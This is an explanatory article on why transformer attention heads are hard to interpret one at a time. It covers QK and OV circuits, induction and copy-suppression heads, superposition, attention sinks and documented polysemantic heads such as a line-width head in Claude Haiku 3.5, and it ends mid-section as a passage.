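# Why attention heads are hard to interpret one at a time: polysemantic heads and the changing residual stream

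## What do attention heads do, and what would it mean to explain one?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in much of the research in this area, has 144 heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a trained network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it runs, have often tried to explain a model by assigning each head a job. This works well for some heads but not for many others, because one head can do several jobs, several heads can share one job, and all heads read from and write to a shared vector whose content changes from layer to layer.

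### The residual stream and the heads that add to it

The shared vector is the residual stream. The model keeps one at each token position, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token, and each layer adds its output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its individual coordinates need not mean anything, since rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores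 determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The MLP projects the position's vector onto a larger set of neurons, typically four times the stream's dimension, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and adds the result back into the stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so even a complete account of the heads would leave most of the network unexplained.

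Programmers usually write an attention layer in a way that hides how separate its heads are. Each head produces a short result vector r. The code strings these vectors end to end and multiplies the long vector by a single output matrix, W_O. Suppose there are 12 heads and each result has 64 entries. The long vector then has 768 entries, and W_O has 768 columns. Cut those columns into 12 blocks of 64, one block per head, and the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices gives

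W_O (r¹, r², …, r¹²) = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹²

Each head in effect has its own output matrix and adds its own vector to the residual stream, with no cross terms between heads. Multiplying all the heads' results by one large matrix is only a faster way to compute the same sum. No head receives the output of another head in its layer, so an experimenter can delete one head's vector without changing the others in that layer. Heads affect each other only across layers, when a later head reads what an earlier one wrote to the stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition.

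### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the stream vector x_j at every position j by a matrix W_V, which gives a short value vector. It averages the value vectors, using weights A_ij for how much position i attends to position j. Finally it multiplies the average by its own block of W_O, which brings the result back to the width of the stream. Written as one expression, the head's output at position i is

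h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The weights come from two further matrices. W_Q turns the vector at the destination position into a query, W_K turns the vector at each source position into a key, and the dot product of query and key is the attention score for that pair. For all positions at once,

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

where softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that each position's weights are positive and add up to one. (Language models also block attention to later tokens, and working code divides the scores by a constant.) The four matrices therefore matter only in pairs. The product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product W_OV = W_O W_V, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from a token and writes once it attends there.

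Both products are large matrices with low rank. The head dimension is often 64 or 128, between a tenth and a hundredth of the width of the stream. In the 768-wide example, W_OV has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64, so it can read from at most 64 independent directions and write to at most 64. Two heads can easily use non-overlapping parts of the stream without interacting. Still, 64 directions give a head far more room than an MLP neuron, which writes along only one.

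Elhage and colleagues often saw a kind of error in small models that shows how separate the two circuits are. Suppose a head attends from the words "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. What the head writes depends on the token it attends to, "keep", and on how strongly it attends. The word it attends from affects only that strength, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The separation also makes the head easier to explain. If one records the attention patterns and holds them fixed, a model made only of attention layers becomes a linear function of its input tokens, and one can study what the heads write separately from where they attend.

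### Why heads looked like natural units

This modularity is one reason researchers hoped each head would have a role they could describe. Another is that a person can look directly at an attention pattern, which is a table of weights between tokens. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how early studies plotted these patterns and found heads that linked verbs to their objects, or "her" to "lawyer". Critics soon showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. Researchers then began to intervene on heads as well as look at them. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the average output over a dataset, which is less likely to put the network into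 a state that never occurs in normal use.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, combined the two approaches in models that translated English into Russian, German and French. They concentrated on the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, which had six layers of eight heads. Ranking the heads by their contribution to the model's output, they found that a few in each layer mattered much more than the rest, and they gave the important ones three kinds of role:

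- Positional heads put their largest weight on the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time, in practice on the token just before or just after.
- Syntactic heads picked out a grammatical relation clearly better than a guess based on the relation's usual distance. In one English–Russian model the best head for getting from a verb to its direct object was right 78 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for the guess. For getting from a noun to its adjective the best head managed 74 against 72, which is hardly evidence of anything.
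- A single first-layer head pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles it chose the rarest token in 66 per cent of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

They then attached a learned gate to each encoder head, penalised the model for keeping gates open, and continued training. On the harder English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 from 29.6. On the subtitles, four encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed.

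This remains some of the best early evidence that heads specialise. But some heads performed more than one of the functions, and functions drifted as pruning went on, with positional heads starting to track syntax as well. A head that does two or more unrelated jobs is polysemantic, and a head that does one is monosemantic. Because the encoder kept training while it lost heads, the roles of the remaining heads partly reflect what the network relearned during pruning. All three roles also describe only where a head attends, not what it writes.

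### The induction head, a clean explanation

The induction head is the standard example of a head with an explanation that covers both. It completes repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has just occurred again, the head makes B more likely. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism, which requires two heads, from the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs.

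Take a passage that contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, with "Dursley" split into several tokens of which the first is "D".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and copies across what it finds there. The stream at "D" now holds a record that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the new "Mrs" from the current token. It forms its keys from the record that the first head left, so each key describes the token one place back. The query for "Mrs" matches the key at "D", and the head attends to "D". It does not attend to the earlier "Mrs".
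3. The OV circuit copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit for "D".

The mechanism depends on the shifted key, which requires the second head's W_K to read from the directions the first head writes to. This is called K-composition. A head can also compose with an earlier one through its queries or values. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would see that the induction head attends to the right token but not why, and would miss the purpose of the previous-token head.

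Several kinds of evidence support this account. If it is correct, an induction head's OV circuit should map tokens to themselves, and the combined circuit from previous-token head to induction head should match tokens with themselves. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions using the eigenvalues of the relevant matrices, which should be positive if a matrix copies. All the induction heads in their model were at the positive extreme on both tests. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then changed the architecture. One-layer models cannot normally form induction heads because they have no earlier head to shift the key. When the researchers let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, one-layer models also became markedly better at using earlier text to predict later text. Ablations in small attention-only models showed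 that almost all of that ability came from the induction heads. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, where the evidence was mostly correlational.

Olsson and colleagues also gave the behavioural definition that most later work uses. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Random tokens make this a hard test because knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, about 3 per cent of heads score 0.3 or more on prefix matching and some reach 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

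Even this model case is not fully understood. A 2023 correction to the framework's composition diagram, which fixed a software error, showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism with the same outward behaviour, which copies a token's position and moves it forward by one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found heads that copy whole words or meanings alongside those that copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) points out that the previous-token head may also have other uses, such as joining words that the tokeniser has split.

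### Features, superposition and two more tools

The heads described so far match and copy tokens. In larger models, heads more often match and copy features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as a word's grammatical number or the language of a passage. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space that can be present to varying degrees. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the framework, restated the induction mechanism in terms of features. A previous-token head turns a feature X into a feature "the previous token was X". An induction head's QK circuit matches X at the current position with "the previous token was X" at an earlier one. Its OV circuit turns whatever feature is at that earlier position into one that makes the model produce the corresponding output.

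A model may represent more features than its vectors have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it works because a high-dimensional space has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was active only rarely, it stored extra features in overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them.

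Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo this packing. Researchers train an SAE, which is a small network, on the activations of a model whose weights they keep fixed. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how the SAE encodes an activation vector h as a much longer code, z = f(W_e h + b_e), and reconstructs h as ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d), where f and g are simple activation functions. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and requires that only a few entries of z be active at once. Researchers hope that each entry will then correspond to one intelligible feature, and they check this by looking at the text that activates it most.

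Activation patching is related to ablation but more targeted. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), an experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, this time overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted one shows which activations are enough to restore a behaviour, while patching the other way shows which ones the behaviour depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats this distinction as crucial. In both cases, the result concerns the prompts used in the experiment.

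### What a full explanation has to predict

A full explanation of a head would cover both of its circuits, predicting where the head attends and what it writes to the stream as a result. The hard part is doing this for any text. Using *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads across large samples of ordinary text, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They would like a written description of each head that is definite enough to check against every example in a dataset. Such descriptions are harder to find for heads than for neurons, they argue, because a head combines two circuits, has high rank, and acts across a whole stretch of context. Induction was the case in which their method ran smoothly from start to finish, but passing the random-token test does not establish what a head does on other text. Olah has argued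 in an online discussion that "most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads", while allowing for some superposition, but the test alone cannot confirm that this holds on ordinary text.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues consider the attention half of the problem the harder one, and they see why models attend where they do as the core remaining question. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to answer it directly in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone, and scored each program by how much its pattern overlapped with the real one. With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69 per cent in GPT-2 Small, 74 per cent in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79 per cent in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. When they replaced the real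 patterns in a quarter of the heads with the programs' predictions, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 per cent.

These figures make the programs look somewhat better than they are. The test text was simple stories, and the researchers replaced the best-fitting heads first. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token, a pattern that is easy to predict and often has little effect. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. The programs also leave the OV circuit unchanged, so they do not explain what any head writes.

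McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, came closer to the full standard with head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. They hypothesised that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit for "love", leaving more probability for "war". In the OV circuit, they found that for 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made its own logit one of the ten that fell most. In the QK circuit, for 95.7 per cent of tokens, a prediction of the token matched that token more strongly than any other.

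They then deleted everything from the head except the hypothesised behaviour. From each attended token they kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit, and they kept attention only to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They measured how far this moved the predictions from those of the unmodified model, and compared that with the shift when they replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average. By this measure the hypothesis accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect across a broad sample of web text. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2 per cent and restricting only the output preserved 81.1 per cent, so most of the loss came from restricting the output. The researchers say they cannot specify exactly when the suppression switches on, or how strongly. The score also does not show whether the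 missing 23 per cent comes from details of the same behaviour that the hypothesis leaves out or from a different behaviour.

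## How can one head do several unrelated jobs?

A head's design doesn't restrict it to one behaviour. Each of its two circuits is a large matrix, and one matrix can hold several rules. How much the rules interfere with each other depends on which tokens trigger them and what the head reads from the tokens it attends to.

### Two jobs in one pair of matrices

Suppose the stream vector at each position is a sum of feature directions, with f_a standing for the direction of feature a. The attention score from position i to position j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every combination of a feature at i with a feature at j:

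score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b f_aᵀ W_QK f_b

Here a runs over the features at i and b over the features at j. One large term is enough for a high score if the others don't cancel it. Luger and colleagues compute this sum for real heads, using a learned dictionary of ten million features. They break down the OV circuit in the same way, pairing features at the attended token with features in the head's output.

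An invented head shows how this leaves room for two jobs. At a closing bracket the head finds the opening bracket, and at a verb it finds the subject. Let q₁ and q₂ be the directions for "closing bracket" and "verb", and k₁ and k₂ the directions for "opening bracket" and "subject". All four have length one and are at right angles to each other. Now set

W_QK = 8 q₁k₁ᵀ + 8 q₂k₂ᵀ

W_OV = w₁k₁ᵀ + w₂k₂ᵀ

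When the head attends from a closing bracket, the opening bracket scores 8 and every other token, including the subject, scores 0. If there are ten other tokens, the opening bracket receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 10), or about 0.997, of the attention, so the head writes almost exactly w₁. When the head attends from a verb, the subject receives the same share, and the head writes almost exactly w₂. If w₁ and w₂ are also at right angles, a later component that reads along w₁ picks up the result of the bracket job and practically nothing from the verb job.

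The jobs would interfere if both triggers occurred at the same position. The opening bracket and the subject would then both score 8, each would get just under half of the attention, and the head would write both results at half strength. No token is both a closing bracket and a verb, so these two jobs can share a head with almost no interference.

### Rank does not count jobs

Each job in this example uses one dimension of each circuit, so a head of dimension 64 can fit 64 jobs with no overlap. It can hold many more query-key pairs if the pairs can overlap slightly.

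Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, worked out how many unrelated pairs one head can handle by giving every item in a vocabulary an arbitrary partner to attend to. In the simplest case, each item has its own axis in the stream. Each partner gets a random signature, a list of n plus and minus ones, where n is the head dimension. This signature is both the partner's key and the query of the item that should find it. A matching query and key score n, since all their entries agree, while a mismatched pair typically scores within √n of zero. For a head of dimension 64, a match scores 64 and a mismatch is typically within about 8 of zero. The usual division by √64 reduces these to 8 and about 1. The head dimension needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of items, so one head of ordinary size could in principle separate thousands of unrelated pairs.

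In a real model such as GPT-2 Small, about 50,000 tokens share 768 stream dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap, and every pair that a head handles adds some noise to the others. In Adler's construction, this noise grows in proportion to the number of pairs per head, so dividing the pairs among many small heads takes fewer dimensions in total. With m items in a stream of d dimensions, a single head needs on the order of (m/d)² log m dimensions, while m/d small heads need only about (m/d) log m between them. Each small head still handles d unrelated pairs, which would be 768 in GPT-2 Small.

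Small trained layers followed the predicted scaling closely, and their heads had only 5 to 24 dimensions at the capacity limit. However, Adler's theory covers only where heads attend, and an arbitrary pair of tokens is a smaller unit than a job. For example, most people would say an induction head does one job, even though it matches each of thousands of tokens to itself.

A single job can also be too big for one head. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) describes a simple function that one full-rank head can represent exactly. Low-rank heads in a single layer cannot even approximate it unless their number grows exponentially with the width of the residual stream. A head's rank is therefore weak evidence of how many jobs it does.

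### Polysemanticity without superposition

An MLP neuron has much less freedom than an attention head, because it writes along only one direction. If a neuron fires on French text and on dates, a component that reads along its direction receives the same signal in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the component also needs the output of other neurons, such as one that fires on dates and phone numbers. Luger and colleagues regard this as superposition by definition.

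A head can write the results of different jobs to different directions, so a later component can distinguish the bracket job from the verb job using this head's output alone. Such a head is polysemantic without superposition. If later components need the output of other heads to tell its jobs apart, the head is polysemantic with superposition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) raises this possibility for heads that recall facts, where a different subset of heads might work together in each context. Luger and colleagues have not determined which description fits their clearest polysemantic example, a head that measures line width among other things.

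Their use of "superposition" is broader than the usual one, which requires more features than dimensions. On the narrower definition, even neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest case has two features at right angles and two neurons, with each neuron responding to a mixture of both features. Rotating the axes would separate the features completely. Sometimes a mixture is also the natural way to do the calculation. A network can multiply x by y using

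xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both, although the network has only two quantities to represent. A network could also store items as combinations of binary digits, in which case each digit would be on for half the items and have no meaning of its own. Such codes appear in theoretical constructions, but ordinary training probably does not produce them in that form.

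It might be possible to split a head that is polysemantic without superposition into several heads with one job each. Luger and colleagues would like to see someone do this for a real head. The invented head's matrices divide neatly, with 8 q₁k₁ᵀ and w₁k₁ᵀ going to a bracket head and the rest to a verb head, but the two new heads together do not behave exactly like the old one. At a verb, the bracket head has nothing to match, so all eleven tokens score 0 and each receives 1/11 of its attention. If one of them is an opening bracket, the bracket head writes w₁ at about 9 per cent strength. The original head would have written it at about 0.03 per cent, because nearly all its attention went to the subject.

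### Competition for attention

The difference arises because softmax weights always add up to one. A head must therefore attend to something, and each token's share of attention depends on the scores of all the others.

This lets a head implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and ten other tokens score 0. When A is absent, B receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 10), or about 85 per cent of the attention. When A is present, A receives about 98 per cent and B less than 2. B's score is 4 in both cases, so the score between the query and B does not show that A has priority. Luger and colleagues have so far analysed attention one query-key pair at a time. They say their method would miss any logic that depends on competition, and they do not know how often heads use it.

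In one common version of this rule, B is the first token in the text. Many heads give that token much of their attention, and researchers call it an attention sink. The vector that a head copies from it is usually small, so attending to it has little effect. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reproduced the pattern in a one-layer model with one head. The training strings were built so that each character usually depended on the one before, but after any of three trigger characters, the model had to repeat the character that preceded the trigger. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character. At the other 61 characters, it attended mostly to the start token, and the MLP made the prediction. The paper also reports a similar switch in Llama 2-7B, where head 25 of layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text.

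*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax head needs a sink for a task like this, where it must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. Attention that uses ReLU, which can output zero for every token, does not need one. An experiment in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) is consistent with this. Adding a gate that could reduce a head's output based on the current context removed the sinks, with little effect on how well the model predicted text. Strong sinks remained when the gate was fixed or depended only on the token or its position.

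A head with one job and a resting place is still monosemantic. But a resting place should make it easier for a head to take on more jobs, because each job can stay inactive until something triggers it. It also makes attention statistics harder to interpret. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of heads in GPT-2, 13 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B and 21 per cent in Gemma 7B put at least 60 per cent of their attention on the sink and the previous token together, with at least 10 per cent on each. Some of these heads may switch between the two tokens, as Guo and colleagues' toy head does, while others may divide their attention between them at every position, and we can't tell from the totals how many do each.

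Competition also limits which jobs can share a head. To find the smallest number in a list, a head can score 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and so on, and so attend mainly to the smallest one present. To find the largest, it needs the opposite order. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, ask whether one head can do both with the same query, with a linear function reading each answer from its output. However the head scores the numbers, there will be a long increasing subsequence of them along which the scores only rise or only fall. If the scores rise, the smallest number in the subsequence receives the least attention, so its value vector has to stand out against those of all the larger numbers. If they fall, the largest number has the same problem.

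They prove that for a sufficiently wide range of numbers, a single head's value dimension or numerical precision must grow at least as fast as the square root of the list's length. Two heads can do the same work with only logarithmic growth. They also discuss a smaller case, the exclusive-or of two bits, which is true when exactly one bit is 1. One head can compute whether both bits are 1 and another whether at least one is, and a linear function of the two results gives the answer. No single head with a linear readout can do it, whatever its dimension, because softmax averages value vectors, so the outputs for 01 and 10 always lie on the straight line between the outputs for 00 and 11. These results depend on the linear readout, and an MLP after the head could recover more. They also concern two jobs at the same position, whereas the bracket and verb jobs never occur at the same position.

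### What sharing costs

The "keep … in bay" error described earlier shows another cost of sharing. Let a be the attended token, b the current token and c the possible next token. Elhage and colleagues write the head's effect on c as

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

where f₁ is the attention from b to a, and f₂ is the change in c's logit when the head attends fully to a. Suppose the head gives "keep" 0.6 of its attention from "in" and 0.4 from "at". Suppose also that full attention to "keep" would raise the logit of "mind" by 5 and that of "bay" by 4.

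| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| at | 0.4 | +2.0 | +1.6 |

The model should raise "mind" only after "in" and "bay" only after "at". With one head, one row of changes is always a multiple of the other, so no choice of numbers can achieve this. In this example the head even raises "at mind" more than "at bay". A second head would solve this, since one head could attend from "in" and raise "mind" while the other attended from "at" and raised "bay".

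Elhage and colleagues think the benefits of sharing probably outweigh the errors it causes, but they did not measure how much harm the errors do. Other parts of a model can compensate for them. For instance, the direct path from the current token to the output can make "bay" unlikely after "in", whatever came before. Elhage and colleagues expected the errors to persist to some extent in larger models, partly hidden by such effects, but had not tested this.

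Copying suits the factored form much better, because what the head should write depends only on the token it attends to. In one of the paper's one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV circuits.

The invented head also avoids the problem, because it reads from a different token for each job. If "keep" served only one of the two phrases, there would be nothing to mix up. Unrelated jobs may therefore be easier to combine in one head than closely related ones. This advantage shrinks in later layers, where the stream at one position can hold features from many earlier tokens. If the opening bracket's position also carried the "subject" feature, the invented head would write w₁ and w₂ together whenever it attended there.

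### Why training would share heads at all

A transformer has a fixed number of heads, usually all the same size, and text contains far more patterns than there are heads, most of them rare. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions, and they note that a model is unlikely to use a whole head for these questions because they make up so little of its training text. A head with one rare job would be idle at almost every position. If two independent jobs each arise at one position in a hundred, they coincide at only one in ten thousand, so they rarely conflict when they share a head.

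A head also has more capacity than a small job requires. Each head in GPT-2 Small has almost 200,000 weights, and linking one feature to another leaves most of that capacity free for other jobs.

In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) show what happens in a toy setting when attention heads are scarce. They trained one-layer attention models to predict two outputs for a new input from a prompt of forty examples, each with six input numbers and two outputs. Each output depended on four of the input numbers, two of which affected both outputs. Predicting one output well took a pair of heads with opposite signs. With four heads, each output had its own pair. With three heads, the arrangement varied between training runs, and in one run a single head acted as the positive head for one output and the negative head for the other. With two heads, both contributed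 to both outputs, even though there were as many heads as tasks. Training therefore separated the tasks when there were enough heads and combined them when there were not, although two overlapping regressions are very different from unrelated jobs in language.

Voita and colleagues could remove most of the encoder heads from their translation models with little harm, which seems to count against scarcity. Adler reads such findings as a sign that models have more capacity than they need for their most heavily used relations. The remaining heads may also have taken over some of the removed heads' work, since training continued during pruning. Voita and colleagues measured the harm with an average score over a test set, which would barely change if a model failed at a job needed in only one sentence in ten thousand.

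## Which heads have been shown to do several jobs?

The clearest case so far is a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers first studied it because it helps the model keep track of line length, and later found that it also links the two halves of a written year and the pieces of a split word. Reports of other heads with several jobs go back to 2023, but the evidence for them varies widely in kind and strength.

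### The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how a model predicts line breaks in text of fixed width, such as an email archive or a court ruling. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up token lengths since the last newline, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability. Newline tokens carry features for the number of characters since the previous newline, which is the line's width. The heads that compute this width are partly different from the heads that count characters within a line.

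That study was about counting. Luger and colleagues then looked at one of the line-width heads on ordinary text and saw three behaviours:

- From a newline, the head attends to an earlier newline. This is the behaviour the line-breaking study had described, and it relies on character-counting heads in the layer before.
- The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". From "776", the head attends to "1".
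- The tokeniser also splits long words. From "ability" in "interpretability", the head attends to "interpret".

These three covered most of the examples the researchers browsed, and few examples fitted none of them.

A head that links three kinds of token pair may still be doing only one job, because it reads vectors, and different tokens can produce similar ones. For example, a single rule such as "attend from a later fragment to the one before it" would link both "776" to "1" and "ability" to "interpret". To check for this, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head wrote its largest outputs and recorded the query, key and output for each. The output is the attended token's residual stream vector after it has passed through the OV circuit, scaled by the attention weight. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA) separately on the queries, keys and outputs. PCA finds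 the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, which lets researchers plot high-dimensional vectors in two or three dimensions.

In all three plots, the pairs formed separate clusters, one for each behaviour. The researchers had coloured the points using simple rules about the tokens, independent of the PCA. For instance, a pair counted as a year if the key was "1" and the query was a three-digit number immediately after it.

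They still treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, not as a test. The directions with the most variation may not affect what the head does. For example, queries for years and for split words could lie far apart along a direction that no key uses, without affecting the attention scores. PCA can also miss a real distinction if two behaviours differ only along directions that vary too little to appear in the plot.

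By contrast, the queries, keys and outputs of the head that helps the same model answer multiple-choice questions each form one continuous cloud. Its OV circuit copied content from the attended token in every example the researchers examined, although different sets of features drove its attention in different contexts. When they passed a "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, the other features that landed nearby also marked content as relevant, even though they were almost at right angles to the first in the residual stream. The same analysis of the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, found only other features for years. Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head has one broad job, but they have not described that job precisely enough to test the idea.

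Even for the line-width head, the description of each job is incomplete. On individual examples, the attention from "776" to "1" came from a feature for the three-digit number and a feature for "1", as expected if the head linked the halves of any such year. But when the researchers changed only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and the feature analysis gave no sign of this cutoff and do not explain it.

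They chose this head because its behaviours separated cleanly, so other polysemantic heads may be harder to recognise. But they found it without much searching and expect to find more like it.

### Earlier cases

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Using the weights alone, they passed each item's embedding through the first MLP, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix, then checked whether the correct successor received a higher logit than any other item in the sequence. A head qualified if it succeeded on more than half of the items across eight kinds of sequence. They found such heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

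The highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, was head 0 in layer 12 (L12H0). It appears to partly use features that represent an item's position modulo 10. The model's representations of "2", "32", "second" and "February" all contain the same feature. When the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth".

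They then tested L12H0 on 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset. At each position, they used a form of mean ablation to measure whether the head's direct effect reduced the model's loss (its prediction error). They used fixed rules to classify the cases where it did. A case counted as succession if the next token was the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most. It counted as an acronym if the next token was an acronym ending in the first letter of the most-attended token, as when the head attends to "Defense" and the next token is "OSD". Two more rules covered copying an earlier token and predicting an item that comes later in a sequence but is not the immediate successor.

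Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the total reduction in loss. Another 28.7 per cent came from examples that fitted none of the rules, and acronyms, copying and later items accounted for the remaining third. The examples in which the head helped most included "14- and", followed by "15", and "Microsoft Test Manager (", followed by "MT".

Acronym prediction is the best evidence here that the head does an unrelated second job. Predicting later items may be a side effect of succession, because the head's OV circuit generally gives later items in a sequence higher logits than earlier ones. Gould and colleagues also emphasised succession and acronyms, calling the pair the cleanest example of polysemanticity then known in a large language model. However, they traced succession through the weights but not acronym prediction. They also noted that both jobs can arise at the same point in a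 text, such as after "the First Limited Corporation," which could be followed by "Second" or "FLC".

Another case from 2023 is head 4 of layer 1 in a four-layer model without MLPs, trained on web text and code. While tracing how this model completes the documentation of Python functions, researchers noticed the head acting as an induction head in one part of the prompt and attending to the last few tokens in another. They then sorted about five million of its attention patterns, one for each position in 5,000 training texts. They labelled a pattern only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of it.

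The head most often attended to the last few tokens. The next most common behaviour was inactivity, in which the head attends to the markers for the start and end of a text. Many patterns received no label, including about 87 per cent of those for two common tokens, each a newline followed by a fixed number of spaces. The researchers believe most of the unlabelled patterns for these two tokens belonged to another behaviour, in which the head attends from one indented line to a more deeply indented one.

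They tested three of the behaviours on code prompts written for the purpose. At the position where each behaviour occurred, they forced the head to attend only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first | Mean probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
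| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same intervention at other positions in the prompts made little difference, so the head contributes to each prediction at the point where the behaviour appears. The prompts were narrow, though. The induction set, for example, used only three pairs of tokens to match and predict. Unlike in the invented head described earlier, the current token does not determine which job this head does, because the same token can go with several patterns. The researchers made little progress in working out how the weights determine which pattern the head follows.

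Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found their example during a survey of every head in GPT-2 Small. They trained an SAE for each layer on the result vectors of all its heads, joined end to end. The direction d_i of each SAE feature therefore divides into one block per head, and the relative length of head k's block estimates how much of the feature that head writes:

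h_(i,k) = ‖d_(i,k)‖ / Σ_j ‖d_(i,j)‖

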